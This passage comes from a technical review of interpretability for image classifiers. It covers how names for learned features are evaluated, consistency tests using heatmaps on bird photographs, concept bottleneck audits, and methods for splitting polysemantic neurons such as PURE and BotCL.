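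A high score shows that the named thing activates the feature, but other things might activate it too. For example, generated pictures of red spots on woodpeckers' heads should strongly activate the wandering woodpecker feature, so the name "red spot" would get an excellent score even though the feature marks a different area on every female.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the general problem with a neuron that is active for pets. The test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for the dogs and the cat.

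| Name | Share of active images that the name fits | Share of images fitting the name that are active | Overlap of the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first measure can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and the second can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Only the overlap (the number of images in both sets divided by the number in either) identifies the correct name. Judging a name by the feature's top images uses only the first measure, so it is biased towards broad names, as is feature-to-concept purity.

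Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for the scores used to evaluate feature names. In one, they randomly removed half of a correct name's labels, as if the name were too narrow. In the other, they added labels, as if it were too broad. A reliable score should fall in both checks. Only five of the 18 scores they examined passed: correlation, cosine similarity, overlap, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC and MAD failed. The researchers intended the checks as a minimum requirement, so the five that passed may have other faults.

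They also advise against evaluating a name on the data that produced it. Using separate data is necessary but not enough when a feature covers two things. If both datasets contain mostly male woodpeckers, the name "red spot" will score well on both.

### Several names, or a better one

If a feature has several meanings (is polysemantic), a method that allows only one name will hide some of them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) addresses this for language models by giving each feature five descriptions. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts spread evenly over the top 1% of a feature's activations and groups them by similarity into five clusters. Another language model is then given the 20 excerpts from each cluster that activate the feature most strongly, and describes what they have in common. If the five descriptions are very different, the feature is probably polysemantic.

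OpenAI had earlier labelled one feature in the last layers of GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. The feature may really respond to such a mixture. But PRISM clusters whole excerpts, and neighbouring texts tend to share a topic whether or not the feature responds to it, as happened with BERT. So a feature that responded only to the word "a" could get five different descriptions.

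Having five descriptions per feature also raises the chance that at least one is right. When the researchers tested GPT-2 XL's descriptions on newly generated text, the best of each feature's five had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.65 for the best of five taken at random from other features. The average over all five descriptions was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for random ones. So the descriptions contain real information, but a typical one is a weak guide to what activates the feature.

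The newest work on image classifiers, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), searches for one better name for a feature. In each round, a language model is given the earlier names with their scores and proposes a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the feature's average activation on them is the new name's score. After ten rounds, the model also proposes a broader name that summarises the best three, and *LINE* keeps the name with the highest score.

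The list starts with ImageNet's class names, but for 25% of the neurons on average, the highest-scoring name was a new one. For one neuron, the search moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting", then tried the broader "table-based exercise", which scored lower. Being able to add names is an advantage over using a fixed word list, as CLIP-Dissect does. If the right word isn't on its list, CLIP-Dissect can only return a related one, and a good feature may then fail a consistency test because its name is inexact.

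LINE's average AUC of 0.95 was higher than CLIP-Dissect's 0.84 and INVERT's 0.82. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC fails the checks of Oikarinen and colleagues, and that LINE and the CoSy test use the same image generator. They therefore also measured the correlation, over a whole dataset, between a neuron's activation and a separate model's judgement of how well the name fits each image. LINE again did best overall, but the paper prints these correlations in tenths, so its average of 0.47 stands for 0.047. Even the best names predict very little of how a neuron's activation varies over ordinary photographs. (A narrow name fits few photographs in a large dataset, which partly explains this.)

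Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image-editing model to remove the named object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the corresponding neuron to almost zero. In other cases the editor failed to remove the object or damaged the picture, so it was unclear whether the name was wrong. LINE may also find only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron, because it searches for the highest activation and a second meaning may produce a lower one.

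### Naming from one half and predicting the other

None of these tests checks whether the heatmap falls on the named thing in each new photograph of a class. The following procedure does, and it also removes the advantage of hindsight. It is a new proposal that combines interactive naming with the advice to evaluate names on separate data.

The tester randomly splits held-out photographs in which the feature matters for the prediction into two halves. Each half should contain the same mix of sexes, poses and activation levels. Photographs of the same individual bird should go in the same half, because otherwise the second half partly repeats the first.

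One person looks at the heatmaps for the first half and writes down a name. It should be a short phrase that someone else could use to draw a region, such as "red patch on the back of the head". The name must not contain "or", and it can't change once the second half is in use. The person may decide that no name fits, and the tester records that as a finding.

A second person, who has not seen any of the heatmaps, receives the name and the second half of the photographs. In each photograph, they outline the smallest region that fits the name, or note that nothing fits. A prediction is correct if the highest point of the feature's heatmap lies inside the outline.

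The share of correct predictions needs a baseline, because a large outline is correct more often. The best baseline compares the same outlines with the heatmaps of the other features for that class. The figures in this example are invented.

| Name | Correct for this feature | Correct for the other features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eye" | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.55 |
| "Bird" | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0.05 |

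"Bird" predicts every heatmap of the feature but also nearly every heatmap of the others, so it hardly distinguishes this feature from them. If even "eye" had a small difference, as it might for the Black-capped Vireo, the class's features would probably all mark the same place. The feature could still be consistent, so the tester should report both columns, not just the difference.

Names that are too narrow need no extra correction, because if the feature marks the whole head and the name is "beak", many of the heatmaps' highest points will fall outside the beak's outline. To catch names that are too broad in content, the tester can mix in photographs where the feature is almost inactive. If the second person finds a "red patch" in many of those, the feature responds to something more specific than the name suggests.

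With 20 predictions, a score of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.09, which is small enough to distinguish a good name from a useless one but too large to distinguish between two good names. The 8 to 10 photographs per species that Qi and colleagues kept for testing would leave only four or five for prediction, so a tester should reserve more photographs before training the explanation network. It also helps to have several people name the feature independently, because one person may have chosen a bad name.

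If the predictions fail, the tester can relax the rule against "or" and repeat the procedure with fresh photographs. Suppose "red patch on the head" fails, but "red patch on the head, or stripes on the body if there is no red patch" succeeds. The feature then follows a rule that people can state, but it stands for more than one thing.

The same test can work without words for a feature that no one can name. The second person studies the heatmaps for the first half and then predicts the heatmaps for the second half. Accurate predictions would mean that the heatmaps follow a pattern people can see but can't easily put into words, which is quite plausible for textures and shapes.

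A program can also do the second person's task. It averages DINOv2's vectors under the heatmaps in the first half of the photographs, then marks the most similar region in each photograph in the second half. If the program predicts the heatmaps well and people don't, the feature may be the kind the Oregon team had in mind, with a consistent meaning that people have no concept for. If both fail, the feature is more likely to be inconsistent, though both could also fail on a consistent feature that responds to compression traces.

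## Finding out why a feature moves, and separating mixed features

A feature can fail a consistency test because it mixes two things, because the part it stands for is out of sight in some photographs, because the heatmaps are wrong, or because it stands for a colour or texture that can appear anywhere on the bird. Splitting the feature helps only in the first case, so the tester has to find out why it failed.

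| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| The part is hidden or absent | The activation is much lower in the images where the heatmap moves |
| The heatmap is wrong | Masking the marked region lowers the activation no more than masking another region |
| The feature stands for something that isn't a part | The marked regions look alike wherever they are |
| The feature merges two things | The activation is high in both places, but the regions look different |
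| The network uses one region as a stand-in for many concepts | Features with different names mark the same region, and masking the named part has little effect |

### Causes that don't call for splitting

A heatmap marks some region in every image, even when the part the feature responds to isn't visible. In a prototype network, for example, one cell of the grid always has the highest similarity. A prototype for feet will therefore mark something on a swimming duck, but the similarity should be much lower than on a standing duck. To check this, the tester compares activations between images where the dataset gives a location for the part and images where it doesn't. If the activation is 9 when the feet are visible and 2 when they aren't, the feature probably hasn't changed its meaning, and the tester can leave out the images without feet.

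The woodpecker x-feature needs the same comparison because females have no red spot. If the feature is almost inactive on females, its heatmaps for them mean little. If it is about as active on females as on males, it must be responding to something else on the females.

The masking check for heatmaps rules out the second cause. A feature that responds to something other than a part, such as fur or golden plumage, scores low against part labels but high on a measure that compares how the regions look, such as the C²-score. Image edits can confirm the diagnosis. For example, if a feature responds to golden plumage, shifting the hue should lower its activation as much on the wing as on the breast.

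It is hard to tell whether a channel merges several things when the regions that activate it look different to people but may share a property, as with the channel that responds to watermarks, whiskers and spiders' webs. The lower-level units that drive the channel are better evidence than the regions' appearance, and the splitting methods described below rely on them.

### How two cues end up in one feature

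*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* gives a six-image example that explains why training merges cues. Three images contain cue A, three contain cue B, and either cue identifies the class. An explanation network could learn one x-feature for A and another for B, or a single x-feature that is active for "A or B". Both solutions reproduce the class score in all six images, so the faithfulness term of the training objective doesn't favour one over the other. The term that keeps x-features different from one another doesn't prevent merging, because merging A and B doesn't create two x-features that rise and fall together. The merged solution also needs one fewer x-feature.

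The Oregon team's argument covers these two terms. The third term, which penalises reconstruction errors, might seem to solve the problem, because "A or B" doesn't reveal which cue an image contains. But two mixed x-features can satisfy all three terms together. (This extension of the argument is new, as are the other calculations in this section that no source is named for.)

| Images | A | B | "A or B" | "A rather than B" |
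|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

If the class score is 1 in every image, "A or B" reproduces it exactly. The products of the two mixed features' activations add up to 3 − 3 = 0, so their cosine is 0, the same as for A and B. Half the sum of the mixed features gives A, and half their difference gives B, so the network can rebuild everything it could rebuild from the separate cues. But the second mixed feature needs negative values, so if x-features can't be negative, the reconstruction term favours separate cues. It favours them only weakly, because its logarithm keeps the penalty for large errors small.

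In the woodpecker's case, A is the red spot and B is the striped plumage that the x-feature marks on females. Males have stripes too, so the split is less clean in real birds than in the six images. The x-feature would then respond to the red spot on birds that have one and to the stripes on the others. So if a tester paints a male's red spot black, a merged feature should keep much of its activation, and its heatmap should move to the stripes.

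The Oregon team considers this a fundamental difficulty. Networks pack many natural features into compact representations, which suits classification but not explanation.

### When several regions are each sufficient

Movement between regions can also accurately reflect how the network works, since about 30% of the ImageNet photographs that the Oregon team searched have more than one sufficient region. The team first suspected this while comparing deletion with insertion. In a photograph of a school bus, a small region was enough for the classifier to recognise the bus, but the classifier remained confident when the team removed that region. For about 80% of the photographs, the search found a sufficient region covering no more than 20% of the pixels.

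If a classifier relies on the head in one photograph and the wing in another, an x-feature that moves between them describes the classifier correctly. Splitting the x-feature would make the explanation easier to read, but forcing it to stay on the head would make the explanation less faithful. The 30% figure doesn't measure how often classifiers switch parts between photographs, because it counts alternatives within single photographs and concerns the class score, not any particular feature. A tester can look for alternatives in a photograph by masking the marked region. If the classifier remains confident and the feature's heatmap moves to a second region, the photograph contains two cues for the class, and the feature responds to both.

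A single heatmap doesn't show such alternatives, so the team devised structured attention graphs. A graph shows several sufficient regions of one photograph and how the classifier's confidence changes when one or two patches are missing from each. In a user study, participants predicted the classifier's output for photographs with some areas covered. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 86% with the graphs. Ordinary heatmaps from two methods did not change accuracy significantly, and average accuracy was slightly lower than with no explanation. Participants took 70% longer to use the graphs. An earlier version, without arrows pointing to the most similar images, did not improve accuracy.

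### One region as a stand-in for many concepts

The opposite problem is a feature that stays in one place when its name implies it should be elsewhere. This is easiest to study in concept bottleneck models, which score a fixed list of concepts, such as "red wing" or "long beak", and then predict the class from those scores. Each score is a named feature, so a tester can check whether the image region that determines the score matches the name.

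Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) did this for bird photographs in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They trained the same model with two sets of labels for 112 concepts. The image-level labels record what one annotator saw in each photograph. The class-level labels, standard in this field, come from a majority vote and are identical for every photograph of a species. If most photographs of downy woodpeckers show a red spot, for example, a majority vote assigns the spot to every female too. The two sets agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs.

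Class-level labels create a shortcut. A model that recognises the species can predict every concept correctly from that species' list, without using the wing or the tail. The head is particularly useful for telling species apart, so the model can use it as evidence for all the concepts.

The researchers used a network called BagNet-33, in which each cell of the grid depends on a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. The highest score for a concept therefore comes from one known patch, so they didn't need a heatmap method, which might mark the wrong pixels. They counted a peak as correct if it lay within about 34 pixels of the right part in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. They tested only concepts that were present, that the model had predicted, and whose part was visible.

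| Part named by the concept | Correct peaks, class-level labels | Correct peaks, image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the peaks cluster on the head. A peak at a random position would land close enough to a given part about 7% of the time, or about half as often if the part were at the edge of the photograph. The 1% for tails is lower than either figure, so the peaks are systematically somewhere else, not just imprecise. Image-level labels reduce the problem but leave tails and legs close to chance.

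A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, like "white throat" and "white belly". It measured how often a concept's peak lay closer to its own part than to the other concept's part. The rate was 0.519 with class-level labels and 0.569 with image-level labels, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so even the better model hardly distinguishes between such parts.

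A feature can be consistent and still have the wrong label. For example, a "wing colour" feature that peaks on the head in every photograph would easily pass the consistency test of Huang and colleagues. Consistency tests therefore have to be combined with a test of whether the label is correct, and masking is the most direct one. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the named part, scores for head concepts fell by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1, while those for concepts elsewhere on the bird fell by only 0.135.

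The table describes one model that the researchers built for the audit, since more common concept models don't produce comparable maps. They also ran the masking test on a concept embedding model, a widely used type that gives each concept a vector as well as a score. Blurring the named part lowered the concept's score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring an unrelated part lowered it by almost as much. But blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the network was using the part even though the concept's score hardly reflected this.

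Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, found a similar insensitivity in models that learn their concepts from other AI models instead of human labels. They blacked out the box around the part that each concept names. On the bird photographs, the concept scores of two earlier models kept 87% and 90% of their value on average. The unfamiliar black boxes could have lowered the scores by themselves, so the small drop is stronger evidence that the models are insensitive to the named part.

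Jeon and colleagues tried to correct this through training. They used CLIP to estimate which concepts fit each patch of an image, and added a penalty when a concept's score depended on other patches. The scores then kept 79% of their value after the concept's part was deleted. Heatmaps covered the labelled point of the right part for 72% of concepts, compared with 65% and 54% for the earlier models, and species accuracy stayed in the same range. This is an improvement, but the scores still depend mostly on something other than the part.

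Restricting the network to small patches also limits the shortcut, at a price. To measure how much the concept scores reveal about the species, Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the scores alone. It identified the species 72% of the time when the scores came from ResNet-50, whose cells can depend on most of the image, and 43% of the time with patches of 33 pixels. The second figure is close to the 37.5% that a classifier achieved from the annotators' own image-level labels. But accuracy on the concepts themselves fell from 95.8% to 90.4%, and to 76.2% with patches of 9 pixels, which are too small to show most shapes and patterns. (Changing the network may also alter more than the patch size.)

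The same shortcut can affect an x-feature, even though an x-feature has no label to contradict. Several x-features of one class marking the same region is a sign of this. A tester can check for this overlap by comparing each feature's heatmaps with those of the other features, as in the test of predicting heatmaps from a name.

### Clustering the images and measuring again

If the evidence suggests a merger, the simplest remedy is to divide the images into groups and measure consistency within each group. The tester represents each image by a list of numbers, such as the average DINOv2 vector under the heatmap, and groups the images with k-means, a standard method that finds k centres and assigns each image to the nearest one. For feature B, the invented feature that marks the head in half the images and the wing in the rest, the between-image term of locality is 0.693 over all images and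 0 within each group. The tester can then present B as two features, each with its own name and heatmaps.

Clustering can make almost any feature look consistent. Consider a feature whose heatmap falls at random on one of five parts. Its between-image term is ln 5, or 1.61. If the tester groups the images by where the heatmap falls, with two parts in one group and three in the other, the average within the groups drops to 0.94. With five groups, it drops to 0. Testing on new images doesn't expose the error if the tester groups those by location too, because each group then contains one part by definition. The tester therefore has to group the images using information other than where the heatmap falls.

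### Splitting a unit by the units that drive it

The units in the layer below can provide this information. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, start from the assumption that each meaning of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit, a set of lower-level units that activates the neuron. For every image, they calculate how much each unit i in the layer below contributes to neuron k:

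Rᵢ = Aᵢ × ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ.

The contribution of lower-level unit i is its activation, A, multiplied by the derivative, which is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes with that of unit i. A unit with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 3 thus contributes 6. The researchers compute these contributions for the 100 images that activate the neuron most, then divide the lists of contributions into two clusters with k-means. Each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron". A new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose centre is closest to its own list of contributions.

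The method split one neuron that responded to both lipstick and boars. It split another, which responded to white spots, into spots on dark round objects and spots on birds' wings. The second split is less obviously right, since "white spots" is a reasonable name for both groups.

To evaluate PURE, Dreyer and colleagues cropped the relevant region from each image and compared the crops' CLIP embeddings, which should be close together within a cluster and far apart between clusters. PURE separated the crops better than clustering the activations of the neuron's own layer did, and nearly as well as clustering DINOv2's embeddings of the crops. The layer's activations probably do worse because they describe everything in the photograph. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, the layer's activations also vary with any aeroplanes or boats in the scene, whereas the contributions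 that PURE clusters largely leave those out.

PURE needs no labels, so it could in principle separate male from female woodpeckers within one species, but a tester would have to apply it to a spread of images instead of the top 100, which might all show males. PURE also doesn't show whether a neuron needs splitting, because k-means returns two clusters whenever the tester asks for two, even if the neuron responds to a single thing.

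*Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that changes the network itself. The method begins with channels that contribute to two classes. Such a channel may detect one thing that both classes share, as with two breeds of dog, or two unrelated things. To distinguish these cases, the method averages the contributions from the layer below over the images of each class and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages. It treats the channel as polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5. The similarity was 0.47 for a ResNet-50 channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers.

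They then replace the channel with three new ones:

1. The first keeps the original connections, except those from lower-level channels that matter mainly for cauliflowers.
2. The second removes the connections that matter mainly for clocks.
3. The third keeps only the connections that belong to neither group.

The first and second channels both contain the shared connections, so adding them counts those connections twice. Subtracting the third channel corrects this. For example, if the clock connections contribute 5, the cauliflower connections 1 and the shared connections 2, the new channels have values of 7, 3 and 2, and 7 + 3 − 2 gives the original 8. The network's predictions therefore stay the same.

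The researchers applied this to every channel in the layer that met their criterion. They chose the connections using ImageNet's training images and measured the result on its validation images. The figures are average activations as a percentage of the original channel's.

| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Third channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114 | −9 | 0 |
| Second class | −21 | 125 | 0 |

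Each of the first two channels responds to one class and barely to the other, which is a clear success. But Hesse and colleagues note that their definition depends on class labels and that the method doesn't apply directly to other kinds of polysemantic channel. The woodpecker merger occurs within a single class, so their search wouldn't find it. The splitting step needs only two groups of images, though, so a tester who knows each bird's sex could treat males and females as the two classes. This makes sex labels worth collecting, even for a small sample.

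Work on this problem continues. *DUNE* (2026), for example, introduces another method for splitting polysemantic neurons that aims to preserve the network's predictive performance.

### Training with a consistency loss

Splitting repairs a feature after training. It is also possible to penalise inconsistency during training, as Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, did with their classifier BotCL. It learns its concepts from the class labels alone. Each concept has an attention map, which serves as its heatmap, and the network averages its own activations under the map to get a vector v for each image. Training then minimises

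−(1/k) Σ (average of cos(v, v′) over pairs of images),

where the sum covers the k concepts and the pairs come from images in which the concept is more active than average. A second penalty keeps different concepts from having similar vectors.

This term penalises "A or B", unlike the training terms for x-features. The six images form 15 pairs: 6 share a cue and 9 don't. If vectors for the same cue are identical and vectors for different cues are unrelated, the average cosine is 0.4 for the merged feature and 1 for a feature that responds to one cue. With nine males and one female, the average is 0.8, so the penalty for ignoring a rare subgroup is much smaller. The penalty disappears if the female's activation is below average, because the calculation then excludes her image.

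People seem to find the concepts fairly consistent. For each bird concept, 30 participants looked at images with attention maps and chose a phrase from a list, or "none of them". They chose a phrase 87% of the time, compared with 95% for regions that the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Pairs of participants chose the same phrase 53% of the time, compared with 60% for the hand-marked regions and 20% for the scribbles. BotCL classified the birds with 74.0% accuracy, slightly higher than an ordinary classifier's 73.1%.

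It is unclear how much of this is due to the consistency loss. When Wang and colleagues varied its weight, accuracy on birds and on ImageNet hardly changed, though very large weights made training fail. They didn't measure how the weight affected the concepts found in these photographs, because no correct list of concepts exists for them.

The loss also has the same weakness as MACE's trained embeddings. The network can learn to represent a head and a wing more similarly while the attention map still moves between them, so a tester should judge the result with part labels or an independent network.

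### How far to split

Every feature becomes consistent if one splits it far enough, since a group with only one image can't be inconsistent. Wang and colleagues' experiment with synthetic images of simple shapes gives a milder example. Their purity score, which differs from the purity of named heatmaps, measures how far each concept covers only one kind of shape. Raising the number of concepts from 5 to 15 increased BotCL's purity from 0.453 to 0.744. Plain k-means with 15 clusters reached 0.978, but its purer concepts were less useful for classification. A classifier using them was only 74.7% accurate, compared with 99.8% for BotCL.

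Separate clusters don't prove that a feature is mixed, either. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) argue that a network can represent one concept in several distant clusters. Their example is "stripes" in a classifier of tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The network has to distinguish tigers from zebras, so images with stripes may form two clusters with other animals in between. Splitting a stripes feature into "tiger stripes" and "zebra stripes" would produce two consistent features but lose what they have in common. Photographs of a single bird species could likewise form one cluster of birds facing left and another of birds facing right.

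A check on held-out images can limit this. The tester uses half of the photographs to choose the number of groups and their centres, then assigns the other half to groups by the contributions of lower-level units, as PURE does, without looking at where the heatmaps fall. The tester then measures consistency within these groups and compares it with consistency within random groups of the same sizes, because small groups look more consistent by chance.

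The table applies this check to two invented features with 20 held-out images, split into two groups of ten. The figures are between-image terms, and those for the second feature are averages over many samples.

| Feature | All 20 images | Groups from lower-level units | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the red spot on 10 males and the back on 10 females | 0.69 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Moves at random among five parts | 1.50 | 1.38 | 1.38 |

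For the first feature, the groups predict where the heatmap falls and the random groups don't, so the split is real. For the second, the drop from 1.50 to 1.38 comes entirely from the size of the groups. With four groups of five images, the average would fall to 1.12 even though the groups would be no more meaningful. The tester should stop splitting when another split no longer does clearly better than random groups.

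This check catches meaningless fragments but not unnecessary ones, since a split into tiger stripes and zebra stripes would hold up on new images. To find unnecessary splits, the tester can name each fragment using the first half of the photographs, then try each name on the other fragment. If each name predicts the other fragment's heatmaps about as well as its own, the two belong together. "Stripes" would pass on both tigers and zebras, whereas "red spot" would fail on the female woodpeckers.
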